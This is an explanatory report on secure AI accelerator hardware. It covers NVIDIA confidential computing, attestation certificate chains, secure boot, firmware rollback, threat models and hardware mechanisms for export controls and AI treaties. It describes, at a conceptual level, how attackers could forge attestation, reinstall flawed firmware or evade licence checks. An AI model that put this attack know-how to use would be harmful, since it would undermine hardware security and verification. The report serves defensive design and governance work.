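# Secure AI Accelerator Hardware: Enforced Access Control, Tamper-Evident Audit Logs and How to Validate Them

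## What a secure AI accelerator is and what it is made of

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), together with its attached memory. In this report, it is secure when its hardware limits who can read its data, who can command it and what they may use it for, and when it keeps a record of its use that nobody can alter undetected. No accelerator on sale does all of this. The closest products protect a customer's data from the company that runs the data centre, which vendors sell as confidential computing. The other capabilities, including shutting down when permission is missing and producing trustworthy records of use, exist mostly as designs.

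Much of the effort goes into protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

### The parts of the machine

NVIDIA's GPUs are the main commercial example, though the company publishes few details of their security design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design of the H100 GPU by intercepting exchanges between the software and the chip, reading the open parts of the driver and checking the results against patents. Much of what follows relies on that reconstruction.

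The compute cores do the multiplying and adding. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside them in the same package and holds the weights while a job runs. For Rubin, the GPU generation now shipping, NVIDIA lists up to 288 gigabytes of HBM and up to 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

Several small control processors manage the chip, and each runs firmware, low-level code that the manufacturer supplies. On the H100, the Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the signatures on the firmware that loads after it. The GPU System Processor initialises the chip and allocates its resources. Another processor, SEC2, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory after use, and it probably also signs reports about the chip's state. NVIDIA's talks and patents differ on which processor does the signing, but Gu and colleagues point out that this does not affect security, because both candidates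 are inside the trusted part of the chip. An attacker who could replace this firmware would control the accelerator, regardless of the cores' protections.

A GPU also needs a host CPU, which runs the operating system and the driver, loads the model from storage and issues commands. The two usually connect over PCIe, the standard link for add-in devices. NVLink, NVIDIA's own link, joins accelerators to each other, and a network card connects the machine to the rest of the data centre. By NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin GPU has 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth and 0.256 terabytes per second of PCIe bandwidth, counting both directions. Its HBM is more than eighty times faster than PCIe, so a job loads the weights once and keeps them in HBM.

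In a confidential job on an H100, the weights start out encrypted on disk. The host decrypts them inside a confidential virtual machine. The CPU isolates this machine from the operator's software and encrypts its private memory, so the weights are readable only within the CPU package. The driver then encrypts the weights again, under a key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both the driver and the GPU can access. The GPU fetches the data, checks it and decrypts it into HBM.

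The weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory until the job ends, because code and data must be in plaintext there at run time, as Gu and colleagues explain. To protect them, the H100 relies on a hardware firewall that stops the host from reading the protected region of HBM, and on the difficulty of probing memory inside a sealed chip package. It is less clear whether newer chips encrypt HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the cost of running language models with such protections, reports that the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, encrypts HBM. NVIDIA's list of protections for the still newer Rubin includes encryption on the links but does not mention memory. Encrypting HBM would only reduce the exposure, because the cores still work on decrypted numbers.

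Large models also expose data on the links between GPUs. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the job has to span several GPUs. The partial results that travel between them over NVLink are unencrypted on the H100 and can reveal as much as the inputs do.

### The cryptography

Almost every design uses the same four tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fixed-length value, often 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same value. An inspector can therefore check whether a chip's firmware matches an approved version by comparing their hash values.

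A digital signature shows who issued a message. The signer holds a private key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. The signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) for a message *m*, and anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message. A manufacturer can sign a chip's public key in the same way, which produces a certificate that the chip is genuine. If someone copies the private key out of the chip, a valid signature no longer shows that a message came from the chip, because the thief can sign anything in its name.

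Authenticated encryption hides a message and exposes tampering. Sender and receiver share a secret key *k*. To send a message *m*, the sender computes (*c*, *t*) = Enc(*k*, *n*, *m*), where *n* is a number used only once with that key, *c* is the encrypted message and *t* is a short tag. If anyone alters *c* on the way, the tag no longer matches and the receiver discards the message.

The *n* in that formula is a nonce, a value used only once. Without it, an eavesdropper could record a valid message and send it again later, and the tag would still match. On the H100, each channel keeps counters that advance with every message, so a repeated message fails the check. Nonces also prevent an old signed report from being passed off as new. The requester sends a random number, which the chip includes in what it signs, so an old report will contain the wrong number.

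Cryptography protects a statement after a chip has made it, but it doesn't ensure that the data behind the statement was true. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) makes this point about secure cryptoprocessors, small components that store keys and sign data with them. If someone corrupts the data on its way to the cryptoprocessor, the signature will still be valid but will be worthless as evidence that the data is accurate.

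The root of trust is a small part of a chip that holds fixed code and a unique secret key, and all later security checks depend on it. Attestation is a statement, signed by the chip, that identifies the chip and the firmware and settings it is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software.

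Physical interference with a tamper-evident device leaves a trace that an inspection will find. A tamper-responsive device reacts to interference by erasing its secrets or disabling itself. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the means to defeat.

### Three purposes

People want such hardware for three purposes, and the party under restraint changes from one to the next.

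One purpose is to keep a tenant's data and model weights private from the operator. The tenant is the party whose model or data runs on the machines, and the operator is the party that physically holds the machines. A hospital that rents GPUs may not want the cloud company to see patient records, and an AI developer may not want it to see the weights. Confidential computing serves this purpose and has paying customers.

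Another purpose is to keep chips from unauthorised users. O'Gara and colleagues describe accelerators that would perform operations only while they hold a valid licence, which is a signed and limited permission from an authoriser such as a government. They also describe chips that report their location, which would help enforce export controls. Here the hardware restrains the operator, who has physical access to the chip and can take as long as needed to attack it.

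The remaining purpose is to let a developer prove to an outsider how it used its chips. The proof might cover how much computation a training run used, the data or the training method, and it should not expose the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of proving that a model took fewer than a stated number of arithmetic operations to train. Many chips would contribute signed figures to the total, and the outsider would learn only that the total was under the limit.

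All three purposes need a root of trust, attestation and encrypted links, but that does not necessarily make today's products an early version of hardware that could serve all three. Petrie and colleagues expect demand for model security, together with American export controls, to drive the technology's development. That seems right for attestation and link encryption, which cloud customers already want. It is less convincing for sealed enclosures, which could keep a data centre's own staff from repairing failed parts. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the physical security of existing TEEs was never meant for a setting in which the operator is the adversary and nobody comes to inspect.

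There is also a political objection, with a precedent in the Clipper chip. The US National Security Agency developed this chip in the 1990s to encrypt voice calls while giving government agencies a way to decrypt them. Concerns about privacy and technical flaws kept it from being widely adopted. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that any scheme for monitoring AI chips needs strong built-in protection against government abuse.

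### Where the idea came from

The oldest predecessor of the secure AI accelerator is the hardware security module, a tamper-responsive device that stores cryptographic keys and carries out operations with them. Some commercial models erase their keys when they detect an intrusion, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest the same response for AI chips. These modules do modest amounts of arithmetic and give off little heat, but an accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so it cannot use the same enclosures without changes.

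CPU makers later built TEEs into general-purpose processors, and researchers tried to extend them to GPUs. Graviton, published in 2018, changed the GPU's command processor, the unit that accepts work for the chip. NVIDIA's hardware was closed to outsiders, so Graviton's designers could test it only in emulation. HIX, a 2019 design, instead changed the connection between the CPU and GPU, but it did not address physical attacks on PCIe and GPU memory. Gu and colleagues observe that the most direct approach was to modify the hardware and firmware, which in practice only the vendor could do.

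*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report on how AI developers could back up their claims with evidence, recommended that industry and academia develop hardware security features for AI accelerators. TEEs were then available only on commodity chips. In one experiment the report cites, training a small image model took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data inside a CPU's TEE and 12.3 minutes without it, so the overhead was tolerable. But leading models had moved to specialised chips, and each new design would need fresh investment in security. The report singled out the guarantee that a model will never leave a particular chip as especially promising.

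NVIDIA GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100. NVIDIA dates the on-die root of trust and measured boot to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Hopper was also the first GPU family to support a TEE, and *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) dates that support to 2023.

Proposals for the other two purposes soon went further. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposed a four-layer stack. A secure processor would decide whether a computation complied with agreed rules. Other components would feed it information, such as the instructions bound for the accelerator. Tamper detection would disable the chip after an intrusion, and an independent power source would keep the safeguards running when the machine was off. The target for convincing prototypes was the end of 2025.

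Petrie and colleagues published a fuller version in April 2025. They place a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that checks how the accelerator is used, between the AI chip and the outside world, and seal both in one enclosure. They also made enforcement of rules optional, so a chip's owner could use the processor only to prove things about the chip. They are confident that some variant is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

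### What exists in late 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for readiness. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most were among the least mature. The guarantee processor, on-chip metering of computation and hardware off-switches were all rated "requires R&D", meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototype.

Ansari's premise that confidential computing covers only a single GPU no longer holds. NVIDIA has released a mode that places eight H100 or H200 GPUs and their four switches under one confidential virtual machine, though without NVLink encryption. Blackwell chips have circuits that encrypt NVLink at close to full speed, but customers had to wait for the software to use them. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user eventually confirmed that an eight-GPU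 system worked with a later driver.

That delay is a reason for some caution about Rubin. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that its Vera Rubin systems were ramping into full production, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that shipments were beginning. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, but so far the account of this protection comes only from NVIDIA.

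| Component | State in late 2026 | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware, root of trust, attestation | Ships | On NVIDIA data-centre GPUs since Hopper |
| Confidential computing on one GPU | Ships | HBM holds plaintext on the H100 |
| Confidential computing on eight GPUs | Ships | NVLink encrypted on Blackwell, not on Hopper |
| Confidential computing across a rack | Shipping with Rubin | Rests on NVIDIA's description |
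| Tamper-responsive key storage | Ships | In separate security modules, not around accelerators |
| Location checks by signal delay | Between prototype and product | Ansari rates the software-only form near-term |
| Tamper-sensing enclosures for accelerators | Prototypes for other hardware | Little tested on AI chips, according to O'Gara and colleagues |
| Meters that users cannot reset | Proposed | Ordinary performance counters ship, but users can reset them |
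| Licence checks and off-switches in the chip | Proposed | Circuit designs exist |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Proposed | Rated "requires R&D" in April 2026 |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Proposed | Ansari rates it speculative |

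## Deciding who the attacker is and what must be protected

A threat model is a written statement of what a system must protect, who might attack it and which attacks it doesn't have to withstand. Designers need one before choosing components, and buyers should read the vendor's, because a defence that suits one customer can be worthless to another.

### Writing a threat model

The first step is to identify the asset that needs protection. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on chips that run neural networks, uses the standard division into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that weights or patient records stay secret. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data, the model or the result, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. Licensing schemes also protect the chip's ability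 to compute, which an authoriser wants to keep from certain people. When a developer has to prove something to an outsider, the asset is the accuracy of the record.

A threat model needs to list attackers separately from the access they have, because one organisation can have several kinds of access. A cloud company's administrator might control all the software on a machine without entering the building. A technician at the same company could have the machine on a bench for an afternoon, and an owner can keep it there for years.

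An attacker's budget determines which attacks are realistic. Ansari expects commercial firms that want to avoid licence costs to look mostly for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government can also buy equipment to measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. States have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The more serious threat from a state is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

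An attacker's total cost depends on how many chips they must unlock. Unlocking *n* chips costs roughly *F* + *nc*, where *F* is the one-off cost of finding a method and *c* is the cost of applying it to each chip. For a firmware flaw, *c* is close to zero, so a $50 million search comes to $5,000 per chip across 10,000 chips. For a physical attack, *c* may be most of the total. A high *c* is good protection for a rule that takes thousands of chips to break, but much weaker protection for model weights, since a thief may need only one chip.

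The last entry is whether the attacker minds being caught, which determines whether a seal and an occasional inspection will do.

### Five attackers on one chip

The operator controls the host's software and has physical access to the machine. A tenant who distrusts the operator needs encryption wherever data leaves the processor packages, and a way to check the chip's state remotely.

A tenant attacking another tenant normally has no physical access to the hardware and has to attack through whatever the two share. One way is through a side channel, an unintended signal such as timing or power use that lets an observer infer secret data. Measuring a side channel often requires physical access, but Lee and colleagues cite remote attacks that used power-monitoring software or circuits on a shared chip. Giving each tenant a whole accelerator removes much of this exposure but leaves some capacity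 idle.

The protection needed changes when the attacker is the chip's owner. Suppose a government limits what a company may do with its own accelerators. The company already has the data and the weights, so encrypting memory protects nothing the government cares about. The hardware must instead protect the licence check, any counter of past use and the key that signs reports, all of which the company can attack in private.

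These defences do little against a dishonest manufacturer, because the chip accepts firmware that the manufacturer has signed and its attestation depends ultimately on keys that the manufacturer controls. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's confidential virtual machines, acknowledges that customers replace trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. A manufacturer's honest mistakes can also undermine these defences. Researchers chained firmware flaws to extract the attestation secret from the first generation of these AMD chips, which made it possible to forge attestation reports.

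A buyer who doubts the manufacturer needs evidence from outside the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small licence-checking circuits on each accelerator. It recommends taking apart a random sample of finished chips and imaging them for unauthorised changes.

The authoriser can also do harm, or lose control of its keys. One of Petrie's design goals is that nobody can use the circuits to block legitimate work, leak data or alter results. Anyone who stole the authoriser's signing keys could license every chip, and destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. One remedy is to require several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys.

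### Covert and overt attackers

A covert adversary is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* introduced the term for cryptographic protocols in which parties who distrust each other compute something together. It defines a deterrence factor ε, between 0 and 1, as the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In the basic protocol, one party prepares two copies of an encrypted circuit and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives ε = 1/2. Ten copies give ε = 9/10. The definition guarantees only this chance of detection, so cheating can still succeed.

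The deterrent therefore depends on what follows detection. If cheating brings a gain *G* and being caught brings a penalty *P*, a covert attacker who weighs the two will not cheat when ε*P* is greater than *G*. At ε = 1/2, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a later paper on the same model, increases *P* by giving the honest party a certificate that proves the cheating to outsiders and that nobody can forge to frame the innocent. A broken seal on a chip similarly needs to show who broke it, because it is of little use to an inspector if the operator can plausibly blame the delivery company.

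For hardware, ε comes from random inspection. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and tampering always leaves a trace. If the operator has altered 1,000 of them, an inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the operator has altered only one, the chance is 0.3%. Seals and inspections can therefore support a limit on total computation, because breaking it takes many chips, but they do little to protect weights that could leak through a single chip. The inspector also has to keep track of chips that the operator reports as lost, since those may be the altered ones.

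An overt adversary has accepted exposure, so the penalty no longer deters it and raising ε makes no difference. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes claims about the past from promises about the future. Tamper evidence is enough for verifying what chips have done, because the other party can discard the records of an altered chip and respond. A promise that chips will obey a limit next year gives little assurance if their owner can openly remove the limiter. To support such a promise, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before the attacker reaches the keys or the checking logic. Such an enclosure is much harder to build, and a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

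*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), likewise distinguishes covertly adversarial settings from openly adversarial ones, and adds a minimally adversarial setting. It suggests that tamper evidence could be sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible.

An attacker can move from one category to the other. For example, a state may hide its violations while a treaty is in force, then withdraw and no longer have a reason to hide them.

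### Four published threat models

| Threat model | Asset | Attacker's access | Scale | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU confidential computing, as Gu and colleagues describe it | A tenant's code and data during use | Host software, GPU settings and the CPU–GPU link | None given | Denial of service; opening the chip package |
| Lee and colleagues | Confidentiality, integrity and availability of a running model | Off-chip parts, the chip itself, or its design and manufacture | None given | Detailed treatment of host software flaws |
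| Petrie | Control over who may use the chip | Physical possession | More than 10,000 chips; a covert project of about $1 billion, or a state | How the authoriser decides |
| Petrie and Aarne | Truth of claims about use, and obedience to future rules | Physical possession, sometimes a role in the design | One chip to millions | Security against every possible attack |

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model assumes that the attacker may control the operating system, read and change traffic on the PCIe link, reflash the GPU's firmware and physically remove the card. The model excludes decapsulation, which means opening the package to probe the chip or its HBM, because dense, multi-layer packaging makes this difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. That difficulty is reasonable protection against an opportunist, but weaker protection against someone who holds thousands of chips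 and can sacrifice some for practice.

Lee and colleagues sort attacks by how much of the hardware a defender can still trust. In an off-chip attack, the accelerator is sound, but the attacker can read or alter its external memory or the wires leading to it. Some designers count HBM as trusted because it is in the same package and has no exposed wires to tap. In an on-chip attack, the attacker measures or disturbs the accelerator itself. The third class is the hardware trojan, a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture that can pass factory tests by activating only rarely. These classes help a designer find the exposed parts, but they don't include a budget or a number of chips, so a designer can't use them alone to decide how much protection is enough.

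Petrie's figures of a billion dollars and 10,000 chips work out to $100,000 per chip, before the attacker's other expenses. The attacker could therefore pay several times the price of an H100 to unlock each chip, so moderate physical protection would not be enough. Petrie proposes making the attacker defeat most of the thousands of circuits on every chip without damaging the surrounding logic.

Petrie and Aarne assume a different attacker for each use case. A company evading domestic rules would tell only a few employees, for fear of whistleblowers, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state secretly breaking a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists to the attack, and a state breaking it openly could assign thousands.

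The common mistake is to use a product outside its stated threat model. Asad and colleagues explain that in AMD's threat model for confidential computing, the company that runs the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) is untrusted, but whoever houses the hardware is trusted not to attack it physically. In current clouds, one company usually does both. Vendors sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud operator, so a customer could easily think it covers everything the operator might do.

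Gu and colleagues note that compromising the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, so the CPU's narrower threat model limits what the GPU can protect against. TEE.fail, an attack that places a device on the CPU's memory bus, needs the kind of access that AMD's model excludes. Asad and colleagues see such results as confirming the boundary AMD set. That is a fair defence of the specification, but it doesn't help a customer who bought the product for protection from the operator's technicians.

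### Private inference in a rented cloud

For example, a hospital might rent GPUs to run another company's model on patient records. The assets to protect are the records, the model's weights and the correctness of the answers. The likely attackers are other tenants, intruders who have taken over the host, and the cloud company's own administrators. Compromising one machine would be enough to cause harm. The cloud company has contracts and a reputation to lose, so it is at worst a covert adversary, meaning one that cheats only when it is unlikely to be caught.

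The requirements are mostly things that a customer can buy:

- A CPU that supports confidential virtual machines. For AMD processors, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, recommend the version that also protects memory against tampering.
- Encryption between the CPU and GPU, and between GPUs if the job needs several.
- Fresh attestation from both processors before the hospital or the model's owner releases any decryption keys.
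- Well-maintained software inside the virtual machine, because attestation identifies a program without showing that it is free of flaws.
- Restricted entry and vetted technicians at the data centre, with a contract that covers physical access to running machines.
- Spare capacity elsewhere, since the operator can stop the job at any time.

This is probably adequate for most hospitals. Relying on the operator's staff is more worrying for a developer whose weights a foreign intelligence service might want, because bribing one technician might be enough to steal them.

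### Chips exported where diversion is feared

In another case, a manufacturer ships accelerators to a country where dealers may pass them on to a prohibited buyer. The asset is the ability to compute, and the attacker is whoever ends up owning the chips. That owner has full possession of them, plenty of time, and perhaps the budget that Petrie assumes. The serious threat is an attacker who can unlock 10,000 chips, since a single unlocked chip would hardly matter.

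The attitude to detection changes along the way. A dealer who still expects inspectors has reason to be covert. Once the chips have disappeared into an unknown building, their new owner does not need to care about broken seals, because nobody will come to look at them. A remote shutdown command has a similar weakness, since the owner can keep the chip offline and shielded from radio signals. This leads to a different list:

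- A register of who holds each chip, with inspections where the host country permits them.
- A chip that stops by default unless it receives a fresh licence made for that chip.
- Physical protection that an attacker has to defeat again on every chip, with no shared secret that would unlock them all.
- Firmware that an owner cannot replace with an older, flawed version.
- Safeguards for lawful buyers, including control of the licensing keys by more than one party and licences that last long enough to survive a network failure.

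Confidential computing provides the signed firmware and the chip's identity. Its memory encryption is irrelevant here, and it doesn't guarantee protection against physical attack, which is a serious gap. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close such gaps.

### A treaty between rivals

Two rival states might agree not to train models above a certain size without safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the state that has to demonstrate compliance the "prover" and the state that checks it the "verifier". The main thing to protect is the accuracy of the prover's account of its chips. The prover's models and code also need protection, because the verifier might use the inspection to steal them.

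The prover owns the chips, runs the data centres and may have helped design the hardware. Breaking the agreement on a meaningful scale would take thousands of chips over several months. The prover acts covertly while it remains in the treaty and may act openly after leaving.

The guarantees that protected the hospital mostly fail here. Isolation protects the party running the job, which is now the suspect. The guards and vetted technicians work for the prover. An attestation report is convincing only if the verifier trusts the manufacturer, which could be one of the prover's own companies. The prover may also distrust a foreign manufacturer's firmware. Excluding denial of service from the threat model now matters too, because a prover that can switch off reporting or leave out some chips can evade verification without forging anything.

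The treaty therefore needs:

- Hardware designs that both sides can examine, with random teardowns to check that the finished devices match.
- Secure boot, the check that lets only approved firmware run, in a form that the prover cannot secretly disable. Baker and colleagues regard tamper evidence with random inspections as the minimum.
- Control over firmware approval that does not rest with a vendor the verifier distrusts.
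- An account of every relevant chip, with refusal to cooperate treated as a violation.
- Tests that return very little information, such as a pass or a fail, so that the verifier cannot extract the model.
- Tamper response, if the treaty promises that chips will keep obeying the rules after a state withdraws.
- Evidence from outside the hardware, such as whistleblowers and national intelligence.

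Proposals differ on how strong the physical protection has to be. Ansari argues for the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard, under which a state that attacks its own equipment should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Petrie and colleagues want devices that resist tampering even by states. Much of the difference comes from what each expects the treaty to do. Evidence of tampering can support verification while both sides still care about being caught, but it cannot hold a state to its promise after that state has decided to leave the treaty. Even when states do care about being caught, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that tamper-evident chips have to come with enforcement, because they help to identify violators but do not stop them.

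Current accelerators are a poor starting point. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the hardware security of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers and vendors found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but they usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

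Baker and colleagues allow that existing chips might still be secure enough. Their alternative is to leave the accelerators as they are and attach separate monitoring devices simple enough for both states to vet. Inspectors would then have to infer what the accelerators are doing from outside signals such as network traffic and power use, which gives the prover more room to disguise the work.

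## Giving each chip an identity, a trusted boot and a way to prove its state

A remote customer or inspector cannot look inside an accelerator and has to rely on what the chip reports about itself. That report can be trusted only if the firmware that produces it is genuine and the key that signs it belongs to one particular chip. Secure boot checks the firmware by having each start-up stage verify the next stage's signature before running it. Measured boot records a hash of each stage as it loads, so that the chip can later report what it is running. The H100 uses both secure boot and measured boot.

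*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes an attack on Arm's Mali GPUs, called MOLE, that works because nothing checks the signature of the firmware loaded onto the GPU's control processor. An attacker who already controls the operating system's kernel can load their own firmware there, then copy protected data at more than 40 megabytes per second or alter an AI model's results. Hasan's proposed signature check took 1.34 milliseconds on average, though only in a software emulation.

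### How an H100 starts

Some boards have an external root of trust, a separate Microchip controller that manages the flash memory holding the GPU's firmware. On these boards, boot starts with the controller, which checks and loads the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The FSP's boot ROM, whose code is permanent, then checks the same firmware again. In the developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, an NVIDIA engineer calls the external controller the more fundamental of the two because it starts first. An attacker who replaced that controller would still have to get past the boot ROM inside the GPU.

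The remaining firmware comes from the host. NVIDIA's driver puts two programs in ordinary memory: a first-stage program for the GPU System Processor (GSP), and the resource manager that runs on the GSP afterwards. It then sends the FSP a message containing the first-stage program's location, a hash, a public key and a signature. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* identifies the hash as SHA-384 and the key and signature as 3,072-bit RSA. The FSP copies the program and then checks the signature on its copy. If it checked the original, the host could swap the program between the check and the copying.

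The chip must check that the public key supplied with the firmware is the manufacturer's, since an attacker could supply their own. A common solution is to store a hash of the manufacturer's key permanently in the hardware.

Once the check succeeds, the first-stage program runs. It sets aside GPU memory, copies the resource manager there, then verifies and starts it. The GSP can then agree on encryption keys with the driver. The previous generation, Ampere, needed a longer sequence in which the driver extracted code from several places and coordinated two processors, so an auditor had more to examine.

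SEC2, the processor that decrypts incoming data, starts last. According to the engineer, the GSP starts it, but Gu and colleagues could not observe the handover because it takes place inside the chip. For Blackwell, Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that SEC2 can start the GSP, but the Linux kernel documentation describes a boot that doesn't involve SEC2. Either arrangement could be secure, but outsiders have to infer which one NVIDIA uses.

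After the firmware loads, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

### From a fused key to a signed report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret device identity key into fuses, which are tiny links on the chip that can change only once. Every GPU has a different key. The chip does not sign its reports with this key directly. It combines the fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive an attestation key:

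attestation key = derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The same chip with the same firmware always gets the same key, and changing the firmware produces an unrelated key. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a similar scheme on another company's accelerator, based on the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) standard. The scheme prevents malicious low-level firmware from obtaining other firmware's secrets. If a flaw leaks one version's attestation key, the repaired version will have a new key. Verifiers still have to reject the leaked key, because anyone who holds it can sign any report.

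A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own local copy | Root |
| Model | NVIDIA's driver | Root |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's driver | Model |
| Device identity | The GPU | Provisioner |
| Attestation | The GPU | Device identity |

The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier discards it in case someone has compromised the driver. The verifier is a program that normally runs inside the tenant's confidential virtual machine. As Gu and colleagues reconstruct the procedure, it works as follows:

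1. The verifier collects the certificates and checks the signatures up to its own copy of the root.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
3. It requests a report containing a fresh nonce, and checks the signature using the attestation certificate.
4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference files for those versions. The files have their own signatures and certificate chains, which it also checks.
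5. It compares the report's 64 measurement records with the permitted values in the reference files. Each record contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.

A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the tenant can mark the GPU as ready, and only then will the GPU run the tenant's programs.

NVIDIA is involved in almost every step. It issues the chip's identity, publishes the reference values, answers revocation queries and offers a remote attestation service that does the checking for the customer. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes an internet standard that separates the device making a claim from the verifier that appraises it and the party that acts on the result. A tenant can get some of this separation by running its own verifier, but it still needs NVIDIA's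 reference files.

The operator usually controls the network as well, and could hide a revocation by blocking the traffic. A verifier should therefore treat an unanswered revocation query as a failure.

Google and AMD engineers have worked on a specification that would reduce the dependence on manufacturers' certificates by letting operators and tenants install their own. The CHIPS Alliance (2026), an industry group for open chip designs, listed the scheme for a conference in October. The chip would generate a new key pair and sign a request tying the pair to the chip's existing identity and measured state. Later checks could use the new certificate, but the first would still depend on the manufacturer, so a dishonest manufacturer could enrol a fake chip.

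### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report identifies the firmware, but approved firmware may still contain errors that let an attacker take over the chip. Mathematical proofs can rule out some of these errors in boot code.

The report also does not show where the chip is. An accelerator smuggled abroad produces the same report as it would in the data centre that ordered it. An operator might also forward a verifier's questions to a genuine chip in another building, so the verifier needs a way to confirm that the answers come from the machine that will do the work.

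The 64 records describe firmware and settings, and the check happens before the tenant's programs run. The check cannot show which model ran afterwards, on what data or for how long. If someone exploits a flaw in firmware that is already running, the hashes taken when it loaded will stay the same.

Sokolov tried extending attestation to the model in a test on an emulated security chip. One register held a stand-in for the model's hash, and the chip signed that register together with a fresh nonce and a hash of the model's output. The verifier detected when Sokolov changed the model's measurement, replayed an old report or substituted a different output. The test used no real model or security hardware, so it shows only that the protocol can work. In practice, trusted code would have to measure the model just before running it, because an operator who controlled the measuring code could record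 one model's hash and run another.

### Keeping out old firmware

Secure boot that only checks signatures is vulnerable to rollback. After a manufacturer fixes a flaw in the firmware, the old version still has a valid signature, so an attacker can reinstall it and exploit the flaw.

*Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) reported that AMD had signed the repaired firmware for its server CPUs' security processor with the same key as the vulnerable version. To revoke that key without also blocking the repaired firmware, AMD would have had to sign the repaired version with another key first.

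The usual defence is to include a security version *v* in the signed firmware and store a minimum version *m* on the chip that can only increase. The chip runs the firmware only if the signature is valid and *v* ≥ *m*. After fixing an important flaw, the manufacturer raises *m* so that the chip no longer runs the flawed version.

Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that chip makers can build into their products, stores this minimum in fuses. The CHIPS Alliance documentation for its boot code lists a 128-bit field for the version, which allows 128 increases over the chip's life if each increase burns one fuse. Other fuses hold a hash of the manufacturer's public keys and let the manufacturer cancel individual keys, a remedy that AMD lacked. Another fuse turns off the version check. An inspector should confirm the state of this fuse on every chip, because setting it removes protection from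 rollback even if the design is correct.

Nertney and Mandakolathur include software rollback among the attacks that NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to withstand. But rollback protection on any chip cannot make an owner install an update, and a chip kept offline can keep running the flawed version indefinitely. Verifiers therefore have to remove the old version from their list of permitted values. Raising *m* also prevents honest operators from returning to the previous version if the new one turns out to be unreliable.

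### Who may approve an update

Whoever can sign a chip's firmware can change nearly everything the chip does, including its licence checks and its reports. Only NVIDIA can sign firmware for the H100. This suits a company that wants security fixes quickly, but anyone who stole the signing key, or a government that could compel NVIDIA to use it, would control every chip that accepts the key.

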